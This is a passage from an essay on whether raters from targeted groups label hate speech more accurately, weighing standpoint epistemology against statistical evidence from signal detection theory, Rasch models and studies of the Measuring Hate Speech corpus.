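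According to the achievement thesis, people have to earn a standpoint, which Wylie describes as a critical awareness of one's social position and the difference it makes to what one knows. Milanovich thinks that Elsabeth has an advantage but, as far as the example shows, no standpoint. She knows that the buttons are missing, but she could know this without having asked why nobody at the college noticed, or whether her embarrassment at waiting by the door reflects a standard that others have imposed on her. People usually work on such questions together.

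Tilton (2024) notes in *That's Above My Paygrade* that standpoint theorists widely reject the automatic privilege thesis, the view that members of a marginalised group know better simply because they are members. Critics often attribute this view to standpoint theorists. The view cannot explain why some people sincerely believe demeaning things about their own group.

A labelling project that recruits raters by identity must therefore rely on the advantage that comes with social position, and it needs a reason to think this advantage extends to judging remarks.

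### Four reasons a target might know more

Suppose someone comments "So pretty for a dark-skinned girl" with a heart under a photograph of a Black woman. Standpoint theorists describe at least four ways a dark-skinned Black woman might understand this comment better than a white rater does.

The target of a bigoted remark has probably heard more remarks like it than other people have. Tilton and Toole quote the philosopher Quill Kukla's observation that bigoted acts are more likely to happen around the people they target, simply because those people are there. Repeated experience also trains attention, so someone who has often heard compliments with "for a" in them will notice those words. Tilton adds that stereotypes clash with what members of a group know about themselves and each other. A woman with many beautiful dark-skinned relatives has evidence against the assumption that dark-skinned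 women are rarely beautiful. But people also make such remarks when no target is present, and a moderator who reads thousands of posts may see more of them than any one target does.

Mistakes also harm her more, which gives her a motive to be careful. She may end up dating a man whose contempt she mistook for kindness, or lose a kind friend she wrongly thought contemptuous. The white rater loses nothing either way and so has little reason to think hard about the comment. Her motive doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who fears one kind of mistake much more than the other may learn to err on the safer side.

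Members of a group also share concepts, such as "colorism", which means prejudice in favour of lighter skin, including among people of the same race. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, points out that someone with this concept can notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. They can also recognise that the comment ranks skin tones, where another reader might see only a clumsy compliment.

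People can be harmed by lacking a concept for what is happening to them. In *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory*, Paciscopi recounts Miranda Fricker's example of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood developed physical symptoms from the stress and could not get legal protection, because the law did not recognise what a senior man was doing to her. Women later named it, and now almost everyone knows the term. An advantage in knowledge that depends on having a concept can therefore disappear as the concept spreads. Some of the advantage may remain, however. Toole argues that a person can know what sexual harassment is and still mistake a case of it for harmless flirtation.

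Finally, the woman has to understand other people's outlook as well as her own. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote of the "double consciousness" of Black Americans, who see themselves partly through the eyes of a racist society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to colonised Māori, who had to learn English while the colonisers didn't need to learn the Māori language. The woman can probably tell why the writer thinks the comment is kind and why it stings. If she replies "thank you!", an outsider may conclude that she didn't mind. Tilton notes that marginalised people sometimes play along with a stereotype because it is in their interest, so their behaviour can mislead outsiders.

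Researchers could test this last mechanism. If in-group raters understand both outlooks, they should be better at guessing how out-group raters will label a comment than out-group raters are at guessing in-group raters' labels.

### From more knowledge to better labels

These mechanisms suggest the following argument for trusting in-group raters:

1. The targets of a kind of remark tend to meet more instances of it, lose more by misjudging it, share concepts for what is wrong with it, and understand how it looks both to those who make it and to those who receive it.
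2. So they tend to have more evidence about such remarks than other people, or to use the evidence better.
3. Someone who has more evidence about a question, or uses it better, is more likely to answer it correctly.
4. In-group raters are targets of the remarks they label.
5. The question on the labelling form is one that this evidence helps to answer.
6. So in-group raters tend to judge the harm of these remarks more accurately than out-group raters do.

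Toole's defence of standpoint theory supports premise 3. She adapts an example from David Christensen, in which two friends have shared restaurant bills for years and have been right equally often when they disagreed. One night, one calculates that each owes $43 and the other says $45. The friends are what philosophers call epistemic peers: they have seen the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so neither is more likely to be right. But if one has drunk too much wine, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. Toole defines epistemic advantage as having more evidence or being more competent at assessing it. We already trust mechanics and weather forecasters for this reason, and Toole argues that marginalisation can give people a similar advantage on questions about oppression.

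This shows that epistemic advantage isn't mysterious, but Toole's definition is too broad. Suppose one friend has seen the bill but is drunk, while the other is sober but hasn't seen it. By this definition each has an advantage over the other, but they can't both be more likely to be right. We can rely on Premise 3 only if the person who is better placed in one respect is at least as well placed in the other. So even if in-group raters have more evidence, the argument works only if they also use evidence about as well as outsiders do, and anyone who suspects them of partiality will deny that they do.

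Toole gives consciousness-raising as another reason to think that some people use the evidence better. In consciousness-raising, people meet to compare their experiences, look for patterns and ask what social arrangements explain them. Toole compares this to medical training. A patient with anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face may think of panic attacks, while a doctor who reads the same file can infer high blood pressure.

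The comparison helps explain how discussion could improve judgement, but a doctor can check the diagnosis by measuring the patient's blood pressure, while a group that decides a remark is contemptuous has no such instrument. Discussion might make its members agree more without making them more accurate. Toole acknowledges that it is difficult to identify who has achieved a standpoint, and instead offers the Combahee River Collective as a clear case. This group of Black lesbian feminists published a statement in 1977 about the failings of the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement. It is a good example partly because outsiders could check whether those movements had neglected Black women.

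Premise 4 is also doubtful. A light-skinned Black man would count as an in-group rater for the comment about the photograph, but he is not the comment's target and may never have received one like it.

### Is it oppression or experience?

The philosopher Lidal Dror asks whether oppression itself gives people an advantage in knowledge, or whether oppressed people merely tend to have more relevant experience and more motive to learn. In *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*, Larson (2026) quotes Dror's two versions of the advantage thesis. On the weak version, marginalised people tend to know more about their own marginalisation. On the strong version, they know more because of their social position as such, which would put at least some of the advantage permanently out of other people's reach.

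Dror accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. Dror's main reason, which Vanello (2025) quotes in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, is that the features that make oppression wrong, such as unequal treatment and restrictions on freedom, are largely objective. Whether people are being treated unequally doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, so an outsider can find out. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience is like.

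If Dror is right, the white mother of a dark-skinned daughter could learn, about as well as her daughter, what "pretty for a dark-skinned girl" conveys, if she has heard it often enough and cares enough to think about it. Dror's exception covers how much it hurts the daughter. For most of what a label might mean, then, group membership matters only as a sign of experience and motive, which researchers could ask raters about directly.

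Vanello replies that Dror and Toole overlook a kind of understanding that only the wronged person can have. Historians know a great deal about the Holocaust that most survivors do not, but we wouldn't replace a survivor's testimony with a historian's. Survivors can explain what it means to live a life partly defined by the camps. Vanello argues that the pain of such a life is part of what made the Holocaust evil, so survivors who describe it are telling us about the wrong itself as well as their own feelings.

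This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a wrong consists only of facts that outsiders can observe. It gives less support to in-group raters than it might seem to, because Vanello explicitly denies that being wronged gives people an overall epistemic privilege, and says that the understanding comes from reflecting on one's experiences and putting them into words others can use. A rater who spends a few seconds on a stranger's comment does neither. The reply does suggest that outsiders who have never heard from targets will tend to underestimate how serious a wrong is, even if they recognize it as a wrong.

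### Why members' beliefs also need interpreting

Milanovich objects to Dror for a different reason, which is that Dror treats the benefits of a social position and a standpoint as much the same. Milanovich thinks the whole purpose of a standpoint is to examine how a social position has shaped one's beliefs. Marginalised people grow up with the same films, jokes and advertisements as everyone else, and may learn contempt for their own group from these. A dark-skinned woman could take the comment under the photograph as a real compliment because she has learned to agree with its ranking.

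Psychologists have found some evidence that people absorb stereotypes about their own group. Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites a review by John Jost, who reports that 40 or 50 percent of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group. In one of the studies, dark-skinned Chileans implicitly evaluated light-skinned Chileans more favourably. An implicit bias is an unconscious preference, and having one doesn't show that a person would misjudge a particular remark. But these findings count against the assumption that experience reliably protects people from stereotypes about themselves.

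Engelstad's explanation also gives a reason to doubt that the risk of harmful mistakes always makes people careful. Someone who is struggling to get through the day may be too tired to question how society works, and may prefer a comforting account of it. Engelstad quotes the philosopher Susan Brison, who observes that women who survive a sexual assault may blame themselves because the alternative is to believe that they could be attacked anywhere at any time. Engelstad concludes that only collective effort reliably leads oppressed people to develop the intellectual virtues that theorists have attributed to them.

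If so, researchers cannot discover a standpoint by counting raters' labels. Milanovich quotes Alison Jaggar as saying that one does not find the feminist standpoint by surveying what women believe under male dominance, just as one does not find the workers' standpoint by surveying workers under capitalism. Descriptive labelling is this kind of survey, because raters give their personal views.

Liam Kofi Bright defines a group's standpoint on a question as whatever would win a hypothetical majority vote of its affected members. He worries that the achievement thesis lets academics decide in advance what marginalised people ought to think and then ignore those who think otherwise. He also uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a majority vote would tend to be accurate. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely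 to be right than any single voter, and larger groups are more reliable still. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Milanovich replies that a majority may have absorbed the same bad ideas. This could be serious, because under the theorem, adding voters who are usually wrong makes the majority less likely to be right. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. Shared ideas also undermine the theorem's assumption that voters judge independently. Voting can therefore make good use of an advantage that members already have, but it can't show that they have one.

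Bright worries that if in-group raters find a comment harmless, a researcher who disagrees can always say that the raters have internalised their oppression, so nothing they say could count against the researcher. Milanovich answers that a standpoint remains open to revision and fails on the evidence if it doesn't fit the experience of the group's members. This is a fair requirement, but it protects members only if they have some say in whether a standpoint fits. Tilton and Toole add that dismissing marginalised people who challenge progressive opinion protects that opinion from criticism it may deserve.

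A researcher who wants to overrule the Asian raters of "All asians love kung fu movies" therefore needs evidence, beyond their disagreement, that their judgment is distorted. The raters' reasons could provide some of it. If a rater says "we deserve it", the researcher has grounds for suspicion, whereas "my cousins post this about each other" is a reason to think the comment is friendly. Critical interpretation requires this sort of information, which a label alone doesn't include.

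### Can outsiders learn to see it?

Some standpoint theorists have gone further than the advantage thesis and said that only marginalised people can achieve the corresponding standpoint. If people without that standpoint also face serious limits on what they can know, then outsiders can never understand another group's oppression well. Tilton calls this conclusion the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis and argues that it is false.

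Tilton's main evidence is a comparison between two white feminists, Susan Brownmiller and the historian Gerda Lerner. Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape argued that rape is a means of social control, but it also repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. The activist and philosopher Angela Davis criticised Brownmiller for this and showed that the myth also harms Black women, by portraying all Black people as unable to control their desires. Lerner had already made this connection in 1972, so Brownmiller's race helps to explain her mistake but cannot have made it inevitable. Tilton thinks that treating such mistakes as inevitable gives privileged people an excuse to remain ignorant, since nobody can blame them for failing to learn what they could not have learned.

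The best reply to Tilton starts from the fact that one example can refute a claim that something is impossible but shows little about how common it is. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who sincerely care about women of colour and cite their work, but misunderstand them while believing they understand. Ortega calls this "loving, knowing ignorance". Such an outsider may be a worse judge than one who has read nothing, because they won't ask for help. Ortega thinks escaping this ignorance takes long and demanding contact with other people's lives.

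Tilton takes the warning seriously but answers that a standpoint comes in degrees, and that reading, conversation and questioning one's assumptions all help. Larson similarly argues that allies can acquire the relevant knowledge second-hand by talking with and listening to members of a group. Both are probably right about people who make the effort. But a company that hires out-group raters for an afternoon has little reason to expect many of them to be as well informed as Lerner. Lerner also credits Black women with seeing the connection very clearly and early, which suggests that even a well-informed outsider may depend on what insiders have already worked out.

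### Should outsiders defer?

To defer to someone is to accept their judgement as one's own without assessing the reasons for it. Tilton and Toole discuss a case that Pearlman and Williams use to argue for deference. A non-binary person tells a listener who is not non-binary that marking all-gender bathrooms with whimsical pictures of mermaids or aliens is harmful. Pearlman and Williams hold that the listener should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because members of a marginalised group have more expertise about their own experiences. Catharine Saint-Croix also defends deference, arguing that members can have evidence about what an experience is like that others lack.

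Tilton and Toole object to making a habit of deferring to marginalised people. Someone who defers stops looking for evidence and doesn't learn why the signs are harmful. They can't explain the judgement to anyone else or recognise the same problem in a different setting. The work of getting things right falls on marginalised people, who already have enough to do. Tilton and Toole recommend giving special weight to marginalised people's testimony where their experience is relevant, and treating a surprising claim as a reason to investigate further.

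A moderator who only needs the right label may not need to understand why it is right. Tilton and Toole accept that we defer to climate scientists because we lack the time to learn climate science, and a moderator with a long queue of posts lacks time too. If in-group raters are more accurate, a moderator who defers to them will make fewer mistakes today. This seems right for a post that group members have already judged. Deference helps less with the next post, which nobody has asked them about, because a moderator who has learned only that mermaids are bad will not know what to do about unicorns.

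Giving speakers special weight is a more sensible policy than deferring to them, but it is not yet usable. Tilton and Toole say the weight should match the speaker's epistemic advantage, so anyone applying the policy has to know how large that advantage is. If it is very large, special weight and deference will nearly always produce the same label.

Flanigan (2022), in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, argues that listeners usually do better not to raise or lower a speaker's credibility because of identity. One reason is that a speaker's experience often supports a different claim from the one they make. A retail worker is an authority on what it is like to earn the minimum wage, but that doesn't make them an expert on whether raising it causes unemployment. The same objection applies to premise 5, since a woman who knows what the comment under the photograph conveys may not know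 whether removing such comments would reduce prejudice.

Flanigan also objects that listeners can't tell who has done the critical work that standpoint theorists require. She imagines a mother who would rather stay home with her children than receive a subsidy for daycare. Other people can't easily tell whether she really wants this or has learned to want it because those around her disapprove of mothers who work. Rewarding people for having a certain background also encourages them to exaggerate. Flanigan's example is the rapper the Notorious B.I.G., who described a childhood without Christmas presents, which his mother later said was untrue. A company that pays extra for in-group labels would likewise give workers a reason to misreport which group they belong to.

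Flanigan favors remedies such as anonymous authorship and blind review, which encourage people to judge what someone says without regard to who says it. That is good advice for readers of an essay, who can examine its argument. But a label comes with no argument, so a researcher who sees "toxic" from one rater and "not toxic" from another can examine only what is known about the raters. A blog post, *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, allows that social position can serve as a proxy for the things that produce an advantage when we can't observe them. Flanigan similarly accepts that experience is usually a fair rule of thumb for questions about what that experience is like.

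The proxy argument justifies relying on identity only while better information is missing. Once a researcher knows how often a rater has encountered such remarks, what reasons the rater gives, or how well the rater has judged similar cases, identity should count for less, and for nothing if it no longer helps predict accuracy.

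## Telling knowledge from partiality in a rater's labels

A rater can make two kinds of mistake, flagging a harmless comment or missing a harmful one. A rater who knows little about how people insult a group will tend to make both, while one who knows the insults well but takes offence too readily will miss few of them but flag many harmless comments. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately can therefore help show whether in-group raters are better informed or just partial.

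### Discriminability and threshold

Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Suppose that every comment gives a rater some impression of harm. Harmful comments give stronger impressions on average, but not always. A rater may find a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur more alarming than a dogwhistle. The rater flags a comment if the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the threshold. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from harmful and harmless comments.

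If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of the same width, a researcher can work out d′ from what the rater flags:

d′ = z(share of harmful comments flagged) − z(share of harmless comments flagged)

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who flags 84% of harmful comments and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. A rater who flags half of each has a d′ of 0, which is no better than chance. The threshold, −z(share of harmless comments flagged), is how many standard deviations worse than the average harmless comment a comment must seem before the rater flags it.

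A rater is then qualified to judge harm if they have a high d′, and biased if their threshold is too low or too high for the task. A person can be both, just as a customs officer who knows smugglers' methods well may still search too many suitcases.

### One gap with two explanations

The following example is invented. Suppose 30% of a set of comments about some group are harmful, and that in-group raters flag more of the set than out-group raters do. Here are two ways this could come about:

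| | Harmful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group raters | 70% | 30% | 42% | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| In-group raters, case A | 95% | 35% | 53% | 2.03 | 0.39 |
| In-group raters, case B | 80% | 41% | 53% | 1.07 | 0.23 |

In both cases the in-group raters flag 53% of the comments and the out-group raters flag 42%, but the in-group raters know more only in case A. In case B they are hardly any better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, and they differ from the out-group raters almost entirely in their threshold for flagging. If the out-group raters lowered their threshold until they flagged 41% of the harmless comments, they would flag about 79% of the harmful ones, nearly as many as the in-group raters do.

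The in-group raters in case A may be biased as well as better informed. Out of 1,000 comments, they miss 15 harmful ones and wrongly flag 245 harmless ones, for a total of 260 mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, they should raise their threshold for flagging, which at its best setting would cut their mistakes to about 136. The out-group raters make 300 mistakes and would make about 247 even with their best threshold.

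The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad, however. A company that deletes flagged posts automatically has more reason to worry about wrong flags than one that sends them to a human reviewer. The low threshold in case A would be right if missing a harmful comment were about eight times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A rater with a low threshold may sincerely believe something like this, and someone with no stake in the matter could share that view. So a shifted threshold is a bias only relative to some decision about how bad each kind of mistake is.

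A rater's threshold is also easier to correct than a rater's ignorance. If raters score comments from 1 to 5, as they did for *ModelCitizens*, a researcher can move the cut-off for "toxic" after collecting the labels, but this won't make a rater notice a dogwhistle they missed.

All of this requires knowing which comments are harmful. A researcher who has only the labels sees 53% and 42% and can't tell case A from case B. The same totals also fit in-group raters who flag 53% of both harmful and harmless comments, and so have no discriminability. A gap in labels alone is therefore not evidence that in-group raters know more or that they are partial.

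Economists who study professional judgement have a similar problem. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) notes that when doctors or judges decide similar cases differently, researchers usually assume that these professionals differ only in their preferences, and so all have the same d′. The paper studies radiologists with a method that lets skill vary too, and shows that researchers can partly separate skill from preference if cases reach the professionals more or less at random. For raters, this means at least that the in-group and out-group must label comparable comments.

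### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Two teams have looked for such gaps in the same collection of comments and given the gaps different names. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe how they built the collection from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments. They paid people in the United States about $7 each to label 26 comments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as how disrespectful it was, whether it dehumanised anyone and whether it called for violence. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the collection has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, and that it records both whom each comment targets and how the raters describe themselves.

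Most comments went to only four raters, so a comment could look hateful just because it had drawn four people who see hate easily. To correct for this, Kennedy and colleagues gave every rater six comments from a shared reference set and arranged the rest so that chains of overlapping comments linked all the raters. They then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical tool that testing experts use to allow for strict and lenient examiners:

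log(pₖ ÷ pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks answer k over the next milder answer, for example "strongly agree" over "agree".
- θ is the hatefulness of the comment. The higher it is, the more likely the harsher answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A comment must be much more hateful to score high on the question about genocide than on the one about respect.
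- α is the severity of the rater. The name is confusing, because a rater with a high α demands more before calling something hateful and so gives milder ratings.
- τₖ is the difficulty of reaching answer k from the one below it, since people use some answers more rarely than others.

Suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 0.5. A rater with α = 0 then has odds of e^0.5, or about 1.65, of picking the harsher of the two answers, which is a 62% chance. A rater with α = 1 has a 38% chance. The second rater's odds are lower by the same factor, about 2.7, for every comment and every question.

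So α works like a threshold. The formula has no term for how well a rater tells hateful comments from harmless ones, so raters can differ only in how strict or lenient they are on all comments. This describes case B of the invented example quite well, where the in-group raters' odds of flagging are 1.7 times the out-group's for harmful comments and 1.6 times for harmless ones. In case A, the factors are 8.1 and 1.3. A researcher who fitted a single α to case A would get a number in between and miss that the in-group raters are better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones.

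In a Rasch model, a rater with unusual knowledge would fit poorly because their answers would depart from the expected pattern. Careless raters fit poorly for the same reason. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose labels they judged to be of poor quality, partly by how well those raters fitted the model. Most of them were probably careless, but a rater who kept noticing something the others missed could have had a similarly poor fit.

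Agreement within a group can be a better sign of knowledge if raters make their errors independently. Two in-group raters would then agree with each other on about 65% of the comments in case A and only 57% in case B. But Kennedy and colleagues point out that several raters may agree on a biased assessment.

Other models do give each rater a separate discriminability. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. One rater flagged 379 comments and another 1,575. The researchers estimated a threshold for each rater and a "discrimination", which is how strongly the rater's labels depend on the severity of the comment. Two of the raters had the same discrimination, 1.47, but thresholds of 2.03 and 0.03. The first would call a comment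 of average severity racist about 2% of the time, and the second about 49%. Raters with similar thresholds could also differ a lot in discrimination.

Cucco and colleagues did not show that labels alone can separate knowledge from threshold, because they had no outside evidence of which comments were racist and inferred severity from the labels too. The raters fell into two clusters, of six and four people, that ranked the comments differently, and each rater's discrimination score measures how closely that person follows the ranking of their own cluster. If all six people in the larger cluster had missed the same dogwhistle, none of their scores would have fallen. The two clusters disagreed mostly about political comments, where outside evidence would have been most useful. The ten raters had similar social backgrounds, so people can disagree this much about racism without belonging to different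 groups.

### Sensitivity or bias

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to find out whether people rate comments about their own race differently. They avoid the term "annotator bias" because they think it suggests a true label, which they say hate speech doesn't have. They accept, though, that a rater who keeps departing from the average is biased in a statistical sense. They use the term "identity sensitivity" instead, meaning that raters with a certain identity are more likely than others to give a certain label.

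They fitted the Rasch model separately to 19,686 ratings of comments that target Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments that target white people, which gave two values of α for each of the 4,276 raters who had labelled both kinds. The difference between the two values shows how a rater's strictness changes with the target, regardless of the rater's general strictness. For comments that the model scores as equally hateful, the median Black rater's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, enough to turn a 50% chance into 59%. For the median white rater, the odds were 0.97 times as high. Individuals varied widely, and both groups included some raters who were stricter when the target was Black and some who were stricter when the target was white.

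The 1.42 may not reflect a shifted threshold, even though the model can represent it only as one. The model estimates a comment's hatefulness from the raters' labels, and roughly three quarters of the raters were white. If white raters tend to miss something in comments about Black people, the model will score those comments as milder than they are, and Black raters who see them correctly will appear extra sensitive.

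In a further analysis of eight racial groups, Sachdeva and colleagues found that people were generally more likely to see hate in comments about their own race. This was statistically clear for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. The result for white raters makes it harder to explain the whole pattern by knowledge that comes from being marginalised. Partiality would explain their result, but so would familiarity, since people of every race may pay more attention to what others say about them.

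Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels from the same corpus and do call such patterns biases. They define bias as a systematic deviation in labelling that arises from who the rater is. To measure it for, say, women, they take the comments that target women and compare women's labels with everybody else's labels for the same comments. Each label is "hate", "maybe" or "not hate". The measure, which they call intensity, uses only the pairs of labels that differ:

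intensity = (M − L) ÷ (M + L)

M is the number of pairs in which the woman gave the more hateful label, and L is the number in which she gave the less hateful one. An intensity of 1 means women gave the more hateful label in every disagreement, and 0 means they did so in half of them.

Giorgi and colleagues made this comparison for 29 attributes, such as being Black, Christian or over a certain age. For 16 of them, raters with the attribute labelled comments about their own group differently from other raters, by a fairly lenient standard of statistical significance. Ten of these groups saw more hate than other raters did, and six saw less. Most intensities were mild, at 0.25 or less in either direction. At 0.25, one side gives the more hateful label in 62.5% of the disagreements. The differences were considerably larger for some groups, including transgender, elderly and Mormon raters.

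This measure doesn't separate the two cases in the invented example either. If raters make their errors independently, the in-group's intensity is 0.27 in case A and 0.24 in case B. A researcher would report a similar, mild bias in both, although the in-group raters are far better at the task in case A.

### What the two vocabularies assume

Giorgi and colleagues say that raters "overestimate" or "underestimate" hate, which normally implies that there is a correct amount. But they acknowledge that they had no correct labels, and that some of the in-group overestimates might be "genuine insights" that other raters had missed. The comparison is also symmetrical, so if gay raters overestimate hate against gay people by 0.2 compared with everyone else, then everyone else underestimates it by 0.2 compared with gay raters. Describing only the gay raters as biased treats the other raters, who are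 mostly straight, as the standard. Without that assumption, "bias" here means only that the groups' ratings differ.

Sachdeva and colleagues prefer the word "sensitivity", which avoids this problem, because they hold that hate speech has no true label. But if it has none, in-group raters can't be right or wrong about it. Anyone who rejects talk of bias for this reason must also give up the claim that group membership is a kind of expertise.

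Sachdeva and colleagues don't quite accept this consequence. They recommend training white raters, where needed, to match the sensitivity of minority raters, because white raters lack their lived experience. They also say they would reject a sensitivity that favours white supremacy. These recommendations make sense if minority raters are more accurate, but that requires a correct answer against which to judge accuracy. They also make sense as a way to protect the people whom hate speech harms most. That may be a good reason to prefer more sensitive labels, but it would support a lower threshold and would not show that minority raters have a higher d′.

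The names for α in the Rasch model also differ. Kennedy and colleagues call it the rater's "perspective", while the UC Berkeley D-Lab, which publishes the dataset, calls it the rater's "survey interpretation bias" on its web page.

Signal detection theory assumes that each comment is harmful or harmless regardless of who rates it. This is reasonable if the question is whether a comment breaks a written rule, or what it conveys to people who know how the words are used. It doesn't hold for descriptive labelling, where raters report their own reactions, so there are no correct answers from which to calculate d′, the measure of how well a rater distinguishes harmful comments from harmless ones.

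### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most direct evidence would come from checking raters' labels against an independent criterion, a way to establish which comments are harmful without relying on the raters being compared. To judge what a phrase conveys, researchers could look at its use on openly racist forums or at what the speaker later admitted. To judge whether a comment broke a rule, they could use the findings of trained reviewers who saw the whole conversation. Psychologists who study judgements of racism have also used historical facts as a criterion.

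How accurate a group of raters appears can depend on whose judgement is taken as correct. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different demographic groups recognised unsafe AI-generated images. The researchers measured whether images that a group scored higher were more likely to be unsafe, and whether the group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones. When they took the judgement of all the other raters as correct, Black groups did worst on both measures. When they instead used the verdicts of experts who followed written guidelines, Black groups no longer came last. East Asian and Latino groups did worst on the first measure, though they separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as the other groups.

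Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not see severity as historically marginalised groups do, but that the guidelines may cover what those groups notice. If so, using the crowd as the criterion penalises a group for knowing something that others don't. Using the in-group's own labels has the opposite fault, because the group then scores well whatever labels it gives. Expert guidelines are better than either if the experts had good reasons for what they wrote. A researcher has to check those reasons, because a high score could otherwise mean only that a group thinks like the experts. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups that score low.

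Even with a criterion, a researcher has to count both missed hate and false alarms, because a rater who flags everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of hateful comments. A useful test would include both dogwhistles and friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. In-group raters who know more should flag more of the dogwhistles and fewer of the friendly uses, while those who only have a lower threshold will flag more of both.

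A reversal of this kind is informative even without a criterion. In *ModelCitizens*, the Asian raters found the remark about keeping "them" from coming here toxic and the one about kung fu movies not toxic, while the other raters found the opposite. A lower threshold can't explain this, because someone who differs only in having a lower threshold flags everything that other people flag and more. Unless the reversal is due to chance, which is a real possibility with three ratings a side, the two groups must have ranked the remarks differently. We would still need the criterion to tell which ranking was better.

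It also helps to see how raters treat content about other groups. Someone who flags more comments whoever the target is has a low threshold in general, which shouldn't be mistaken for loyalty. Giorgi and colleagues found general tendencies of this sort, with older raters mostly seeing more hate than others and younger raters less. They suggest that younger people may be used to the way people talk online. If so, the same question arises of whether younger raters are better at reading such language or simply numb to it.

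If in-group raters flag more only when the comment is about their own group, either knowledge or partiality could explain it, because people tend to know most about the groups they care about. The kinds of comments they flag can help distinguish the two. Partial raters should be stricter even about plain insults to their own group, which take no special knowledge to judge. Better-informed raters should differ from outsiders mainly over coded or ambiguous remarks.

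Outsiders need the same scrutiny, since their thresholds shift too. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that novice raters who saw a social group as highly competent labeled more posts mentioning that group as hate speech, and that raters were less alert to hate against groups they saw as incompetent. Sachdeva and colleagues found that liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see hate in comments about Black people, and in their data Black raters were only slightly more likely than others to be liberal. A white rater's labels for such comments may therefore depend on stereotypes or politics, so they are no safer as a neutral baseline than a Black rater's.

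Finally, raters can give reasons for others to check. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend surveys that let raters explain their ratings, and Mishra and colleagues recommend interviews and similar methods alongside the statistics. If an in-group rater explains that "them" and "here" belong to an old refrain about foreigners, an outsider can look up the refrain. If outsiders with no stake check such a reason and change their labels, the in-group rater probably knew something they didn't. Outsiders can't do this when a rater only insists that a comment is offensive.

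Outsiders may also give way out of politeness, or because they think they ought to defer, so a change of mind in front of the person who gave the reason is weak evidence. A researcher could show outsiders the written reasons anonymously, then ask them to label new comments without any explanations. If the reasons contained real knowledge, the outsiders should miss fewer harmful comments without flagging more harmless ones. If they flag more of both, the in-group raters have passed on their threshold for calling a comment harmful.

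## Whether distance from a harm improves judgement

People who prefer outsiders' labels usually assume that involvement in a harm distorts a person's judgement of it, and that outsiders are not involved. The argument from stake depends on both assumptions, and psychologists have evidence about each.

### How victims and perpetrators tell the story

In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people for true stories about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the differences between the two are hard to attribute to the sort of person who tends to become a victim or a perpetrator.

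When people wrote as victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or senseless. They placed the incident in a long history and described harm and resentment that continued afterwards. When they wrote as perpetrators, they gave understandable reasons for what they had done and tended to treat the incident as a single episode that was now over.

Baumeister and colleagues suggest that such quarrels could arise when someone puts up with a series of provocations in silence and finally gets angry about the latest one. The other person knows only about that one and thinks the anger is out of proportion. The man who praised his colleague's English could be in this position if he doesn't know that he is the twelfth person to say it to her. She, in turn, may not know that he meant well. Part of what each would call the other's bias is missing information, so a judge would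 need to hear from both of them.

The stories people wrote as victims and as perpetrators can't show which were more accurate, because they described different events and there was no independent record to check them against. People may also pick a different kind of event for each role, such as a serious grievance as a victim and a trivial misunderstanding as a perpetrator.

Stillwell and Baumeister later removed this problem by giving everyone the same story. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997), participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. The researchers could then compare each retelling with the original. Victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both distorted it more than a control group did. This happened in all three studies, including one in which participants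 told the story again a few days later and one in which the researchers asked some of them to be as accurate as possible.

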